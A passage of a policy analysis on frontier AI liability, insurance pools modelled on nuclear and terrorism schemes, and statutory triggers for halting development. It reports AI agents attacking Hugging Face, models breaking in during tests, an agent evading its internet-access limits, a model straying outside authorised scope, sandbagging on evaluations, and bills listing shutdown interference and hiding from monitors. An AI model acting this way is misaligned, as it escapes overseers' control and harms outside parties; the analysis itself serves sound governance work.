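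The November proposal would require independent testing before military use and make contractors disclose known risks, the limits of their tests and significant incidents. Companies that knowingly concealed serious risks, recklessly disregarded warning signs or misrepresented their systems could face civil liability. This remedy is narrower than the complaint that prompted it, because a company that carelessly missed a risk it should have anticipated has concealed nothing and may not have been reckless, so it could keep the existing defence. To close this gap, drafters should withdraw the defence from any contractor that failed to carry out the required tests, regardless of what it knew.

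Courts sometimes hold government contractors liable for harm. *A Red Line and Oversight Framework for Government AI*, a proposal on the Alignment Forum, cites *Al Shimari v. CACI*, in which a federal appeals court in 2026 upheld a $42 million verdict against a defence contractor for harm from services it provided under government direction. The case concerned the abuse of prisoners at Abu Ghraib in Iraq, which is very different from a design flaw in software. According to the proposal, no court has yet held an AI provider liable on a comparable theory.

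### What officials and courts have said since

The White House's Super Intelligence Force is considering whether and how existing liability laws can hold AI companies accountable, according to Baker Botts' *Recent Developments In The Trump Administration's AI Strategy* (2026). The task force first met in the last week of October, weeks after Bessent told Congress that liability was the best guarantee of safety. So the administration chose to rely on existing law before its task force had established how far that law applies.

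The Force had already issued a warning on 9 October, after Anthropic disclosed that its models had sent the police a fake tip during testing. It told companies to report incidents and repair any harm, and said it would not tolerate late notification or "a failure to take responsibility". A company might well obey, given how the government treated Anthropic in June. But the warning gives victims no new right to sue. Novak's *DOJ Launches ‘Super Intelligence’ Task Force Because Apparently We’re Still Doing This* describes a separate Justice Department task force, which targets foreign actors and fraudsters who misuse American AI, so it won't settle what developers owe.

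Weil returned to the subject on 30 October in *Liability Could Rein In Rogue AI Agents. Current Law Falls Short* (2026), which called for legal changes to make companies liable for what their systems do. Congress may be more receptive from January, when Democrats take control of both chambers after the November elections, though Trump could veto a bill.

No court has yet ruled on a catastrophe or a rogue agent. In November, civil-society groups led by the Alliance for Secure AI sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX's AI business. TRT Haber's *ABD'de 5 büyük teknoloji şirketine yapay zekanın güvenlik riskleri nedeniyle dava açıldı* reported that the groups accuse the companies of building ever more powerful models that they know they can't control, and that the groups want the work to stop. A plaintiff in federal court must show an actual or imminent injury particular to itself,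 which is difficult when the feared harm would fall on everyone. Hugging Face could meet that requirement much more easily because it has already been injured.

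## Using private insurance, and knowing where it stops

A developer that loses a lawsuit pays after the harm has happened. If the law requires the developer to buy insurance first, it pays annual premiums in advance to an insurer that loses money by underestimating the danger. The insurer therefore has a reason to study the developer's safeguards before anything goes wrong.

### How an insurer can regulate

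An insurer chooses its customers and sets the price and conditions of their cover. The Institute for Law & AI lists the usual tools: making safety standards a condition of cover, charging safer customers less, auditing customers, and refusing claims from those who break the policy's terms. Cyber insurers, for example, often require multi-factor authentication, a second proof of identity on top of a password. An AI insurer could require a developer to isolate its test systems, and raise the premium if an agent escaped from one.

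The best-known case for this is the essay *Underwriting Superintelligence* (2025), in which Rune Kvist, Rajiv Dattani and Brandon Wang argue that insurance, technical standards and audits reinforce one another, because auditors check developers against the standard and insurers use the results to set prices. They also founded a business on the idea, the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC). According to Fortune (2025), Kvist was Anthropic's first product hire and Dattani was chief operating officer of METR. The Star's *What if AI goes rogue?* (2025) reported that AIUC had raised $15 million, and that large insurance companies provide the policies for customers who meet its standards. These insurers may therefore lose much more than AIUC if its standard is too weak.

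Trout, Dattani and Kvist, in *Insurance might be the key to making AI secure*, compare AI insurance to Benjamin Franklin's fire insurance in Philadelphia, which rewarded safer building. AI Frontiers' *Don’t Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees* uses the example of car insurance instead. Because American car insurers pay for crashes, they fund an institute that rates how well cars avoid hitting pedestrians, and they want its ratings to be accurate.

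AI Frontiers argues that this makes insurers better judges than licensed private evaluators, who have no comparable stake. Ball proposes that private bodies certify developers, who would then be protected from some lawsuits. Connecticut has enacted a milder version. From July 2027 the state may license up to five verification bodies, and proof that an AI deployment passed their checks will carry a defined weight as evidence in civil cases, according to CSIS's *The Insurance Industry’s Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption*. Fathom, the non-profit that developed this approach, sponsored the CSIS paper, and Ball was a Fathom fellow when he wrote his proposal.

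A certifier that approves a dangerous model may lose its licence, while an insurer that does so pays the claims. But the insurer's losses are capped at the policy's limit. If that limit is $50 million, the insurer has no financial reason to care whether an attack does $100 million or $100 billion in damage.

### Whether insurers reduce losses

Insurance can also make people careless because someone else will pay, a problem economists call moral hazard. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (Trout, 2025) reviews the evidence on when insurers' efforts to prevent losses outweigh this carelessness. Trout works at AIUC but says the company did not fund the research.

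Pollution insurance is the most useful comparison. Studies found that it appeared to reduce the harm from rare, severe accidents, such as oil spills and leaking storage tanks. With frequent, minor pollution, it helped a little at best and sometimes made the problem worse. In another study, American drivers who let their insurer monitor them became 30% safer. These drivers were already safer than average, so the result may not apply to those who would refuse monitoring.

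American Nuclear Insurers, which covers nuclear plants, employs nuclear engineers to inspect the plants and adjusts premiums based on what they find. This shows that an insurer will work hard to understand a catastrophic risk. But federal inspectors were visiting the same plants, so it is unclear how many accidents the insurer's inspections prevented.

Cyber insurance is the main counterexample. Cyber risk, like frontier AI risk, involves fast-changing technology and deliberate attackers. *Why Liability and Insurance Won't Save AI* (Schwarcz and Wolff, 2025) uses cyber insurance to argue against relying on insurers. As CSIS summarises its findings, insurers competed on price and breadth of cover, their security requirements stayed shallow, and they arguably financed more ransomware by reimbursing ransoms. CSIS accepts this account, although it wants insurance to work for AI. It blames the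 failure on insurers' inability to see inside their customers' systems and on the lack of shared incident data.

A liability insurer can also cut its costs without preventing any harm, by helping its customers avoid blame. For example, it might advise a developer not to put a safety concern in writing. Trout considers this the most severe failure of regulation by insurance. Strict liability reduces the problem because a developer gains less from hiding carelessness if it has to pay whether or not it was careless.

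Competition also weakens insurers' incentive to fund safety research, because a rival may use the results and undercut their price. Trout finds better records among specialist insurers and customer-owned mutuals. He concludes that insurance could reduce catastrophic AI risk if a single specialised insurer covered a few leading developers, but that the market won't produce such an insurer without a legal requirement. The pollution and nuclear evidence seems to support this, but no insurer has tried it with a technology that changes as quickly as AI.

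### Pricing a policy

The fair premium is the price at which an insurer would break even over many years, before its expenses:

fair premium = yearly chance of a loss × amount the insurer pays.

For a $2 billion policy with a 1% yearly chance of a full loss, this gives

0.01 × $2 billion = $20 million.

Nobody knows whether the chance is 1%. If it could be anywhere from 0.1% to 5%, the fair premium is somewhere between $2 million and $100 million.

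An insurer learning from experience would correct such a mistake very slowly. Suppose it charges $20 million a year and the true annual chance of a claim is 5%. It loses an average of $80 million a year, but has about a 60% chance (0.95^10) of going ten years without a claim. After ten such years, the premium would look higher than necessary, and a rival might offer a lower one.

The actual premium would be well above $20 million, because the insurer must keep money ready for a claim. If it held the full $2 billion in reserve and its investors wanted an extra 5% a year for putting that money at risk, that would add $100 million, bringing the premium to $120 million, or 6% of the policy limit. Insurers told Trout they might charge 6% to 10% for limits of a few hundred million dollars, and he expects cover to become hard to find much above $500 million.

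The charge for capital also weakens the reward for safety. If the developer halved the chance of disaster to 0.5%, the fair premium would halve too, falling by $10 million, but the total would fall only 8%, from $120 million to $110 million. That discount won't pay for much safety work. The insurer's conditions probably matter more than its prices, because the insurer can require a safeguard without knowing exactly how much risk it removes.

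### When thousands of policies fail together

Insurers normally rely on their customers having accidents at different times. Suppose an insurer covers 10,000 companies that use AI, each with a 1% yearly chance of a $1 million claim. If the claims are independent, the insurer expects about 100 a year, costing about $100 million, and will almost never see more than 130.

If all 10,000 companies use the same model, and the claims come from a single defect that has a 1% chance of appearing each year, the average cost is still $100 million a year. But the insurer pays nothing in most years and then $10 billion at once. Premiums of $100 million a year would take a century to add up to that much.

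Kevin Kalinich of the insurance broker Aon said insurers could absorb a loss of $400 million or $500 million at one company, according to AI Central's *The coverage gap*. But they can't price the risk that a widely used model fails and causes thousands of claims at once. CSIS reports that the Geneva Association, the insurance industry's think tank, tested generative AI against nine traditional criteria for an insurable risk. Generative AI failed three outright, including the criteria that the largest possible loss be limited and that the insurer be able to know what it is covering.

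Past claims are of little help to insurers. Losses involving AI have ranged from 812 Canadian dollars, after Air Canada's chatbot invented a discount, to Anthropic's $1.5 billion copyright settlement. These losses vary too widely to give a useful average, and none of them resembles an epidemic or an attack on a power grid.

Still, insurers have priced some disasters with very little data. Trout looked at cyber, pandemic, nuclear and terrorism cover and found that insurers did fairly well with dangers they had recognised, even those they could not measure well. They did badly with dangers they had not considered, such as the attacks of 11 September 2001 and the long lockdowns of 2020, which governments did not foresee either. Biological weapons, cyber attack and loss of control are at least recognised dangers, so insurers could set a rough price for covering them.

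An insurer would need good information about the models to set even a rough price. CSIS cites an analysis by the reinsurance broker Gallagher Re, which found that insurers could not judge Mythos because Anthropic had restricted access to it. The most relevant tests may also be classified. Insurance therefore depends on government and independent testing, which some of its supporters hope it will replace.

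### War and state-backed attack

In 2017, malware called NotPetya disabled computers at the drug company Merck and many others. The United States and its allies blamed the Russian military. Merck's insurers refused to pay about $1.4 billion, citing their policies' exclusions for acts of war. A New Jersey appeals court sided with Merck in 2023, and the parties settled in January 2024, a day before the state's Supreme Court was to hear the case.

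Since March 2023, Lloyd's of London has required standalone cyber policies sold in its market to exclude state-backed attacks that significantly impair a country's ability to function. These are the attacks a national-security framework is meant to address. If a foreign intelligence service stole a model and used it to shut down a power grid, a policy with this exclusion might pay nothing. The insurer and the developer could also spend years arguing about who was behind the attack while the best evidence stayed classified.

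AI agents can also cause disputes over what an insurance policy covers. According to CSIS, an analysis of the Hugging Face attack advised security chiefs to check how their policies define a "user". If the definition includes only employees and contractors, the policy may not pay for losses caused by a rogue agent.

### What insurers cover and exclude in 2026

Much American commercial insurance uses standard wording from the Insurance Services Office (ISO), part of the data company Verisk. In January 2026 ISO introduced three optional exclusions for generative AI. The broadest removes coverage for bodily injury, property damage, and personal and advertising injury (which includes defamation) from a company's general liability policy, according to National Law Review's *The New AI Coverage Fight*. Another removes coverage only for personal and advertising injury. The third applies to injury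 and damage under the part of the policy that covers a company's products and finished work, according to *Insurer Interest in AI Exclusions Growing as Risk Becomes Omnipresent* (Jergler, 2026).

CSIS reports that more than 60 insurers had filed to use AI exclusions by the summer, and that state regulators had approved over 80% of the requests. Some insurers wrote their own exclusions, including W.R. Berkley, whose version excludes any claim involving "any actual or alleged use" of AI. A company could therefore lose its cover because of an accusation alone.

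An insurer can have approval for the exclusion without having used it. AIG told regulators it had no plans to use it, and a lawyer quoted by Jergler said nobody would know how widely insurers were using the new wording until customers renewed their policies. Jones Day's *“A-Eye” On Coverage* (2026) noted in April that many ordinary policies still covered AI losses.

By autumn the exclusions had become a common worry. Saini (2026), in *Broad AI Exclusions in Insurance Policies Could Create Uncertainty, Marsh CEO Says*, reported that John Doyle, chief executive of the insurance broker Marsh, warned in October that broad exclusions could create "real confusion and uncertainty". Lucas (2026), in *Why your clients probably aren’t covered for AI*, reported in November that the exclusions were spreading through general liability and professional policies, and that most customers had not checked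 theirs. Erin Kenneally told Hinton (2026), in *AI Exclusions Are Spreading*, that most companies have not bought AI-specific policies. Her company aims to sell insurers the evidence they need to price AI, so she gains if they write more AI coverage.

Several insurers sell small amounts of AI cover. According to CSIS, Armilla offers up to $25 million for errors, poor performance and regulatory violations, and AIUC offers up to $50 million. Munich Re pays when a model falls below an agreed level of accuracy. The largest reported policy belongs to OpenAI, which had up to $300 million of cover for new AI risks in October 2025. That would be enough for a $100 million claim, the value of the computing power Hugging Face requested after the July attack to strengthen the AI community's defences, but it is only 0.03% of a $1 trillion loss.

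The insurance scholars Kenneth Abraham and Catherine Sharkey think the worry that AI is uninsurable is exaggerated, because existing policies already pay some claims and a separate AI insurance market will grow, as one did for cyber risk. They may well be right about ordinary business losses. GovAI's *Underwriting the Agent Economy* argues that insurers could offer AI policies with limits in the billions by 2030 if the industry coordinates. Even then, private insurance would fall far short of covering the losses from a catastrophe.

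Most of this market exists to make businesses comfortable using AI, which is also CSIS's main goal for it. China's government has told its insurers to expand cover for AI and other priority technologies for the same reason. A law meant to protect the public from catastrophes needs a different kind of insurance, which covers the developer for harm to outsiders.

### The American nuclear scheme

Congress passed the Price–Anderson Act in 1957, when private insurers would not cover nuclear plants at a price electricity companies could afford. It has renewed the Act several times, most recently until 2065. The Act provides for accident coverage in layers.

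The operator of each large plant must buy $500 million of private liability insurance, which American Nuclear Insurers provides. If an accident costs more, the operators of all the large reactors share the excess, whoever caused it. Each owes up to about $166 million per reactor, including a surcharge for legal costs. With about 95 reactors in the scheme, the second layer is worth

95 × $166 million ≈ $15.8 billion,

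which brings the total to about $16.3 billion. No operator has to pay more than about $25 million per reactor in a year, so the pool could take more than six years to collect everything. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission adjusts the operators' shares for inflation every five years.

Operators owe nothing above that total. The Act commits Congress to take whatever action it considers necessary to compensate victims, but sets aside no money. CSIS describes the federal government as standing behind the private layers, which is true only in the sense that Congress has made this commitment. In 1957 the government promised up to $500 million of its own money, but the operators' pool later replaced that promise.

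In return for the cap, the operator is responsible for the whole loss even if a supplier caused it. After a serious accident, it gives up most of its legal defences, and victims don't have to prove carelessness. The scheme excludes acts of war.

Critics call the cap a subsidy because operators don't pay for damage above $16.3 billion. The scheme has also had only one large test, the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island. That accident cost insurers about $71 million, which the first layer covered easily, so the pool has never been used.

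### State backing for terrorism cover

Affordable terrorism insurance largely disappeared after September 2001. The Terrorism Risk Insurance Act of 2002 requires insurers to offer it with most commercial policies, and in return the government shares the largest losses. Under the 2019 renewal, which runs to the end of 2027, the government pays only if the Treasury Secretary certifies an attack as terrorism and the industry's losses exceed $200 million. Each insurer pays a deductible equal to 20% of its previous year's premiums in the relevant lines of business. The government pays 80% of the insurer's remaining losses, and total cover is capped at $100 billion a year.

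An insurer with $1 billion in such premiums and $700 million in claims would pay the first $200 million and a fifth of the remaining $500 million, for a total of $300 million. The government would pay the other $400 million.

The government charges insurers nothing in advance, although it can recover some of the money later through a surcharge on policies. CSIS cites a July 2026 report which warns that the lack of an advance charge amounts to a subsidy and has encouraged moral hazard. The report, apparently the one GovAI also published, has 37 co-authors from AIUC, insurers, AI developers and elsewhere. Britain set up its scheme, Pool Re, after Irish Republican Army bombings in London. Pool Re requires insurers to build a common fund first, and the Treasury lends to it if the fund runs out.

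As they stand, neither scheme would cover most AI disasters. The American one can cover a cyber attack if the Treasury certifies it as terrorism, but an AI system could escape its developer's control without a terrorist being involved.

### Layers for frontier AI

CSIS and the AIUC report both prefer the nuclear model, in which the industry's own money comes before the taxpayer's. The report suggests that private companies keep about the first $500 million of a loss and that an industry pool add some tens of billions. A version for five frontier developers might look like this:

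| Layer | Nuclear plants | Frontier AI example |
|---|---|---|
| Kept by the company | A small deductible, if any | $0.5 billion |
| Private insurance | $500 million | $1.5 billion |
| Industry pool | About 95 reactors at $166 million, or $15.8 billion | Five developers at $10 billion, or $50 billion |
| Total | About $16.3 billion | $52 billion |
| Above the total | Congress promises to act | The statute has to decide |

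For a $12 billion loss, the developer would pay $0.5 billion, its insurer $1.5 billion, and each of the five pool members $2 billion. For a $1 trillion loss, the scheme would pay $52 billion, or 5.2%. Victims or taxpayers would bear the other $948 billion.

Even the $52 billion is uncertain. If the disaster bankrupted the responsible developer before it paid into the pool, the scheme would shrink to $42 billion or less. Losing one AI developer's contribution would cut the pool by a fifth, compared with about 1% for one reactor in the nuclear scheme. Mehta (2026), in *Macro-Prudential AI Governance*, points out that a technique for bypassing one company's safeguards may also work on its competitors' systems. Several pool members could then face claims of their own just when they owed money to the pool.

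Sharing losses also has mixed effects on safety. Each developer would have $10 billion at stake in its competitors' conduct, and so a strong reason to watch them. But the developer that caused the disaster would pass four-fifths of the pool's bill to the others. The scheme could reduce this problem by charging riskier developers a larger share and letting the pool recover its payments from whoever caused the loss.

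Trout would require a few leading developers to hold at least $2 billion of cover for named catastrophes. He wants the government to encourage them to form a mutual insurer, and to threaten to make insurance companies provide the cover jointly if they don't. He cites a nuclear mutual, Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited, as a precedent. But it mainly insures its members against damage to their own plants, so it is weaker evidence of how well a mutual would protect outsiders.

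### What a statute would have to settle

Calls for compulsory insurance come mostly from researchers. Yoshua Bengio, a computer scientist who shared the 2018 Turing Award, wants governments to require AI companies to carry liability insurance, as nuclear plant operators must. AI Frontiers and Trout make similar proposals. No prominent American bill of 2026 appears to require frontier developers to insure against catastrophes, so a drafter would have little legislative text to copy.

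The statute should set the minimum cover in dollars and specify who may provide it. Large companies often insure themselves through a captive, an insurance company they own. A captive moves money within the company and has no independent reason to demand better safeguards. OpenAI and Anthropic have reportedly considered using one. Trout would bar captives that insure only their parent company, and would accept only insurers with strong credit ratings. The cover should also continue for some years after a developer shuts down or changes insurers, since people may discover the harm late.

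Insurers will exclude the most dangerous events if the law lets them. Trout expects them to leave out biological, chemical and nuclear weapons and failures of critical infrastructure, which would defeat most of the purpose of requiring insurance. The statute should therefore list the events that every policy must cover, including unauthorised acts by the developer's own agents during internal tests. No private insurer can cover war, so the government could pay for state-backed attacks itself, with a named official deciding within a fixed time whether an attack qualifies. The insurer could pay victims in the meantime, and the government would repay the insurer if the official found that a state was responsible.

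Someone also has to pay for losses above the insurance limit. The Future of Life Institute's model bill on strict liability, Tsalidis's *AI Responsibility for Catastrophic Harm Act* (2026), finds that catastrophic AI harm could exceed what any individual victim or downstream company can absorb or insure. If the government promises to pay the excess, it should charge developers a yearly fee so that it isn't giving them free insurance. If it makes no such promise, the developer should remain liable for the excess with all its remaining assets. Capping liability at $52 billion would shield $48 billion of the assets of a developer worth $100 billion.

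Finally, the statute must specify whether a developer that loses its insurance has to stop work. The insurer's refusal has little force if the developer may continue, but if it must stop at once, a private company could halt a frontier developer with no duty to give reasons or hear an appeal. Insurers also sometimes leave a whole market for reasons unrelated to any one customer's conduct, as they did after September 2001, and an automatic halt would then stop careful and careless developers alike.

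A statute could treat these cases differently. An insurer would have to give the developer and the regulator 60 days' notice, with written reasons, before ending a policy. If the insurer objected to that developer's safeguards, the developer could not start a new large training run or release a new model until it found other cover or the regulator overruled the insurer. If insurers were withdrawing from the whole market, a government-organised pool would provide temporary cover at a high price. Work could then continue unless the regulator had separate grounds to stop it.

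## Setting the conditions for slowing or halting development

A developer can be fully insured and pass every audit, and its newest model can still do something too dangerous for development to continue. The statute has to give regulators legal grounds to stop that work before an emergency occurs. Otherwise officials will apply older laws beyond their intended purpose, as they did with the June letter to Anthropic.

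A rule for slowing or halting development has to state:

1. the trigger, which is the fact that lets the state act
2. the measure, such as a delayed release or a shutdown
3. who decides
4. the standard of proof
5. how long the restriction lasts
6. the restart test, which is the fact that ends the restriction
7. how the developer can appeal.

Drafters can easily forget to include a test for when development may restart. Without one, the developer doesn't know what to fix, and an official can keep a restriction in place by doing nothing.

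The amount of proof required to order a halt should depend partly on how long the halt will last. As in Judge Hand's negligence test, a halt is worth ordering if it costs less than the expected loss it would prevent. Suppose a halt costs $30 million a day and would prevent a $100 billion disaster. A ten-day halt costs $300 million, so it is justified if the chance of disaster exceeds 0.3%. A ninety-day halt costs $2.7 billion, so the chance must exceed 2.7%. A judge who required proof that the disaster was more likely than not would refuse both halts at those probabilities.

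Nobody can check a figure like 0.3%, and an official could claim it for almost any frontier model. A better rule would require strong proof of something observable, such as a failed safeguard, and let Congress decide in advance how long a halt that fact justifies. The official would then have to prove that the safeguard failed, which is much easier than proving that a catastrophe was coming.

### The pauses of 2026

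OpenAI and Anthropic both paused some of their own work in 2026, and those pauses are the best available evidence of what a halt involves. OpenAI paused first, after its agents attacked Hugging Face. On 18 August it announced that it had paused "deployment-focused" reinforcement learning on its latest models for two weeks, Axios reported. Its largest planned run of this kind stayed on hold until 28 August, according to OpenAI's *Path to Astra*. Earlier that month it had also paused internal work on GPT-6 Astra that did not meet its new, stricter controls.

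In a 31 August post, Anthropic disclosed that after break-ins by its own models, it had halted external cyber evaluations and paused its higher-risk training environments for several weeks.

On 20 September an agent in an OpenAI training run got around the limits on its internet access and contacted an outside AI service. OpenAI stopped the run. It then said it would pause "all other training, evaluation, and inference with tool-use (defined broadly)" for its most capable models, according to Press Trust of India. The Associated Press instead linked the pause to incidents over the summer in which agents had probed US government websites. Days later, Reuters relayed a report that OpenAI had shelved the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra because in internal tests the model did not reliably stay within its authorised scope.

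| Pause | Cause | Scope | Length | Restart test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, August | Attack on Hugging Face | Reinforcement learning meant for deployment | Two weeks, and until 28 August for the largest run | OpenAI's decision |
| Anthropic, summer | Break-ins during its own tests | External cyber evaluations and riskier training environments | Several weeks for the training environments | Anthropic's decision |
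| OpenAI, September | Training incident, or the earlier probing of government sites | Most capable models, at least when using tools | At most about eight weeks | OpenAI's confidence in added safeguards |
| GPT-6.1 Astra | Straying outside its authorised scope | Public release | Missed its October date | OpenAI's decision |

The eight-week figure is an inference. According to Zvi's *AI #195*, OpenAI had released GPT-6.2 Astra by 19 November, so the pause had presumably ended by then, at least for that model. OpenAI had promised to resume training only when it was confident that it had additional safeguards in place. Because the condition was the company's own confidence, outsiders can't tell from the release whether OpenAI met it.

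The pauses weaken one objection to slowdown rules, that nobody can stop part of a modern AI company without stopping all of it. OpenAI and Anthropic paused particular kinds of training and kept selling their products. The pauses also show how carefully a drafter has to describe the scope. In OpenAI's September statement, "with tool-use" might limit only inference, or training and evaluation too. The press read the statement as a pause in training. If a regulator had used those words in an order, the company could have chosen the narrower reading.

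They are less reassuring about restarts. OpenAI resumed its largest run on 28 August, and the September incident happened 23 days later. It may have happened in a different run, but whatever OpenAI checked before resuming did not prevent it.

### Why Anthropic dropped its pledge

Anthropic's safety policy once included a pledge to pause development if the company lacked adequate safeguards, but the version that took effect on 24 February 2026 dropped it. Semafor reported that the company wanted to avoid slowing development and would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

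The reasoning is that if two companies are level and one stops for three months, the public still faces the danger from the other, and the company that stopped has lost three months to a rival that may be less careful. But nobody has a significant lead in a close race, so a condition like Anthropic's would rarely require anyone to pause when companies are most tempted to cut corners. Anthropic did pause some work that summer without having promised to, though only for weeks and in selected areas.

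A law that binds every American frontier developer would remove competition as a reason for refusing to stop, except where the competitor is foreign. The law would have to apply to rivals with equally dangerous models at the same time.

### Measures from mildest to most severe

Delaying a release costs the developer some sales but takes nothing from existing customers. White's *AI safeguards debate marches on for US policymakers, AI developers* reported in September that Senators Ted Cruz and Amy Klobuchar have been negotiating a bill that could require government approval before companies launch certain models. A delay does not, however, address the danger from a model that is already dangerous inside the company.

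Restricted access lets chosen customers use the model before the public can. It suits models with cyber capabilities because it gives defenders a head start. The statute should limit how long it lasts, since those customers have an advantage over everyone else until it ends.

Halting some training addresses danger inside the company. An order to halt could cover only training runs above a certain size, or runs in which agents have tools that reach outside networks.

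A cap on automated AI research would limit how much of that research AI systems do with little human involvement. Suppose a developer uses 1 million chip-hours a day for research, including 300,000 for experiments that its AI agents design and run. A 20% cap would require it to shift 100,000 of those chip-hours to experiments that a person has approved. The developer could evade the cap by having one engineer approve hundreds of experiments an hour, so the rule would also need to define approval.

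Shutdown is the most severe measure for the public, because hospitals and utilities may depend on the model. The US House of Representatives' *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026) directs officials to consider milder steps, including slowing the model down, switching off one capability, or moving customers to a backup or an earlier version. It also requires the developer to preserve the model's weights and activity records after an order. Investigators would need both, but preserved weights can still be stolen.

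### Five possible triggers

#### A dangerous capability without matching safeguards

This trigger fits the danger best, because a model that can help with a biological weapon may be acceptable only with strong safeguards. It also makes clear when development can resume, which is once the safeguards work.

The necessary safeguards depend on what the model can reach. Mehta, who proposes adapting bank regulation to frontier AI, gives a rough measure of the damage a misaligned model could do:

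compute at risk = training compute × autonomy × reach.

Autonomy and reach run from 0 to 1, relative to the most autonomous and most widely deployed systems so far. A model trained with 5 × 10^26 FLOP that has an autonomy of 0.8 scores 4 × 10^24 in an isolated test environment with a reach of 0.01. If the company connects the same model to many of its internal systems and its reach rises to 0.25, the score rises 25-fold to 10^26. A rule that applies only to new models would miss that change. Mehta also sets a minimum reach for very capable models so that isolation alone never makes one look harmless, which is a sensible precaution after the attack on Hugging Face.

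Mehta cites evidence that some models can deliberately do badly on evaluations they recognise, which makes the tests the weak point. A low score should therefore count for less if testers have found signs of deliberate underperformance.

#### A serious incident

An incident is easier to prove than a capability, but by then something has gone wrong. A long halt after every report would also give companies a reason to hide incidents, as very large punitive awards would. Drafters can reduce this incentive by making the first halt short and limiting it to the affected system. The halt would last longer only if the company could not explain the cause or had concealed the incident.

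#### A missing or failed evaluation

A missing report is the easiest trigger to prove, since an official only has to check whether it arrived. The response should usually be to delay the release. The trigger should apply only if the developer is at fault for the missing report, because a shortage of evaluators could otherwise halt careful companies.

The statute also has to prevent a company from meeting the requirement with a great deal of poor testing. Mehta would weight each tester's hours by independence and by access to the model. With his illustrative weights, full access counts as 1 and ordinary use through an outside interface as 0.2. Suppose company staff spend 1,000 hours with full access and an independence weight of 0.3, while fully independent testers spend 400 hours with outside access only. The total is

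(1,000 × 0.3 × 1) + (400 × 1 × 0.2) = 380 weighted hours.

Giving the outsiders full access would raise it to 700 with no extra hours of work. The weights are guesses, as Mehta acknowledges, and hours measure effort rather than safety. But such a rule would give companies a reason to grant evaluators access.

#### Insecure weights

If a thief could copy a model's weights, delaying its public release wouldn't help, because the thief could take them before the release. Halting new large training runs makes more sense, since each stronger model adds to what someone can steal. Rob Wiblin, host of the 80,000 Hours podcast, thinks Congress could require companies to fix their security before they train more powerful models, and he expects support from both parties.

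The FRONTIER Act's definition of catastrophic risk includes risks from storing a model, but its emergency power covers only development, deployment and internal use. The Secretary of Commerce could require better security as a condition of using a model, but might have no authority over an unused model stored on a badly protected server.

#### AI research that outruns human oversight

Acceleration in AI development is the hardest trigger to measure. METR's estimates of how much faster Anthropic was improving its models varied so much by method that the regulator's choice of method could have determined whether a rule triggered by a doubling of speed applied.

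Mehta proposes combining slow and fast signals. Ordinary requirements would follow an average over the last few weeks or quarters, which is difficult to game, and a single dangerous test result could tighten them at once. That would help with sudden jumps, but it still measures speed, which is dangerous mainly when people can't keep up. Drafters could measure oversight more directly by having an examiner sample the changes that AI systems made to a training run and check how many a qualified person understood and approved before they took effect. If the share fell below a published level, the developer would have to cut back its automated research until it recovered. Nobody has tested such a measure, so it should start as a reporting duty.

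### The suspension power in the FRONTIER Act

The FRONTIER Act has the most complete procedure of the main texts. The Secretary of Commerce may suspend or restrict the development, deployment or internal use of a model that presents an "imminent catastrophic risk". The order can apply to particular users, purposes or means of access. It also covers modified versions of the model, and later models trained in substantial part on its outputs, so a developer can't avoid the order by copying the model's abilities into a new one.

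The Secretary first issues a provisional order, which needs only a preliminary determination. Before issuing it, the Secretary normally gives the developer notice and a chance to fix the problem, unless the danger is too urgent. If the developer received an order on 1 March, it would have until 11 March to ask for a hearing. The Secretary would then have 30 days to decide, and the provisional order would lapse on 15 April at the latest. Before that, the Secretary could issue a final order with a written finding and its factual basis. A final order lasts 90 days, and the Secretary can renew it any number of times, with a new finding each time.

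Each order must state the criteria for lifting it and describe any corrective action that would help. The Secretary must lift the order once those criteria are met or the imminent risk has passed, and must respond within 14 days if a developer applies to have it lifted. Violations carry penalties of up to $10 million a day, and wilful violations can lead to up to ten years in prison.

The appeal is weaker because the department hears the first challenge itself and, apart from constitutional claims, no court may review a provisional order until a final one exists. If the Secretary let a provisional order run for 45 days and never issued a final one, the developer would lose 45 days of work with no ruling on whether the order was lawful. Letting a court review any order after about ten days would fix this.

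The Act also makes this procedure the only way for any federal official, including the President, to restrict a frontier model because of imminent catastrophic risk. That clause looks like a response to the June export controls, but it might not have stopped them. The Commerce Department's letter relied partly on the risk that foreign military intelligence would obtain the models, and an official could argue that the clause does not cover that reason.

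### The other texts

Anthropic's draft bill is narrower. According to Baker Botts, the government could block a model's release or use only if the model posed a foreseeable, near-term risk of a catastrophe from a biological weapon, a cyber attack or escape from its developer's control. Commerce would have to persuade a federal judge, and no other federal agency could suspend a model. Automated AI research is not among these grounds, although it is one of the four risks in Anthropic's policy proposal. The power to block "release or use" also may not cover training.

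The AI Kill Switch Act lets the Secretary of Homeland Security, acting through the government's cybersecurity agency, order a proportionate response after determining that a listed incident has occurred. The list includes interfering with a lawful shutdown instruction, hiding activity from a monitoring system, and unintended conduct that kills at least 10 people or does at least $100 million in damage. It also includes any "loss-of-control scenario", in which a system pursues a goal that its developer or operator did not intend. Read literally, this might cover a customer-service agent that started giving unauthorised refunds, though the proportionality requirement should rule out a shutdown in that case. But the bill sets no time limit on an order and no test for restarting a system, and a request for reconsideration is denied if the Secretary doesn't answer within five days.

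California has proposed a shutdown power of its own. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed a bill with a similar idea in 2024 but revived the idea in a September order (Kuang, 2026, *Newsom orders new AI safety rules for state agencies*). Four outside experts advised on the resulting report, which Newsom announced on 18 November (Governor of California, 2026, *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger*). The report recommends compulsory safety standards, independent testing from training onwards, emergency shutdown orders and a power to cap recursive self-improvement.

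UA.News' *California proposes emergency shutdowns of dangerous AI models*, relaying the Turkish agency Anadolu, reports that officials would need "compelling evidence" of an imminent catastrophic threat or of a serious risk of losing human control to order a shutdown. The order would take effect at once, but a court could suspend it. Officials would have to choose the least restrictive measure that removed the threat and lift the order when the imminent danger had passed. According to CalMatters' *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases*, the power would apply when a company refused to contain its system.

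| | FRONTIER Act | AI Kill Switch Act | California's recommendations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trigger | Imminent catastrophic risk | A listed incident outside structured testing | Imminent catastrophic threat or serious risk of losing control |
| Measure | Suspension or restriction, including of training | Proportionate action up to shutdown | Least restrictive action up to shutdown |
| Who decides | Secretary of Commerce | Secretary of Homeland Security | State officials |
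| Proof | Preliminary determination, then a written finding | Determination that the incident occurred | "Compelling evidence" |
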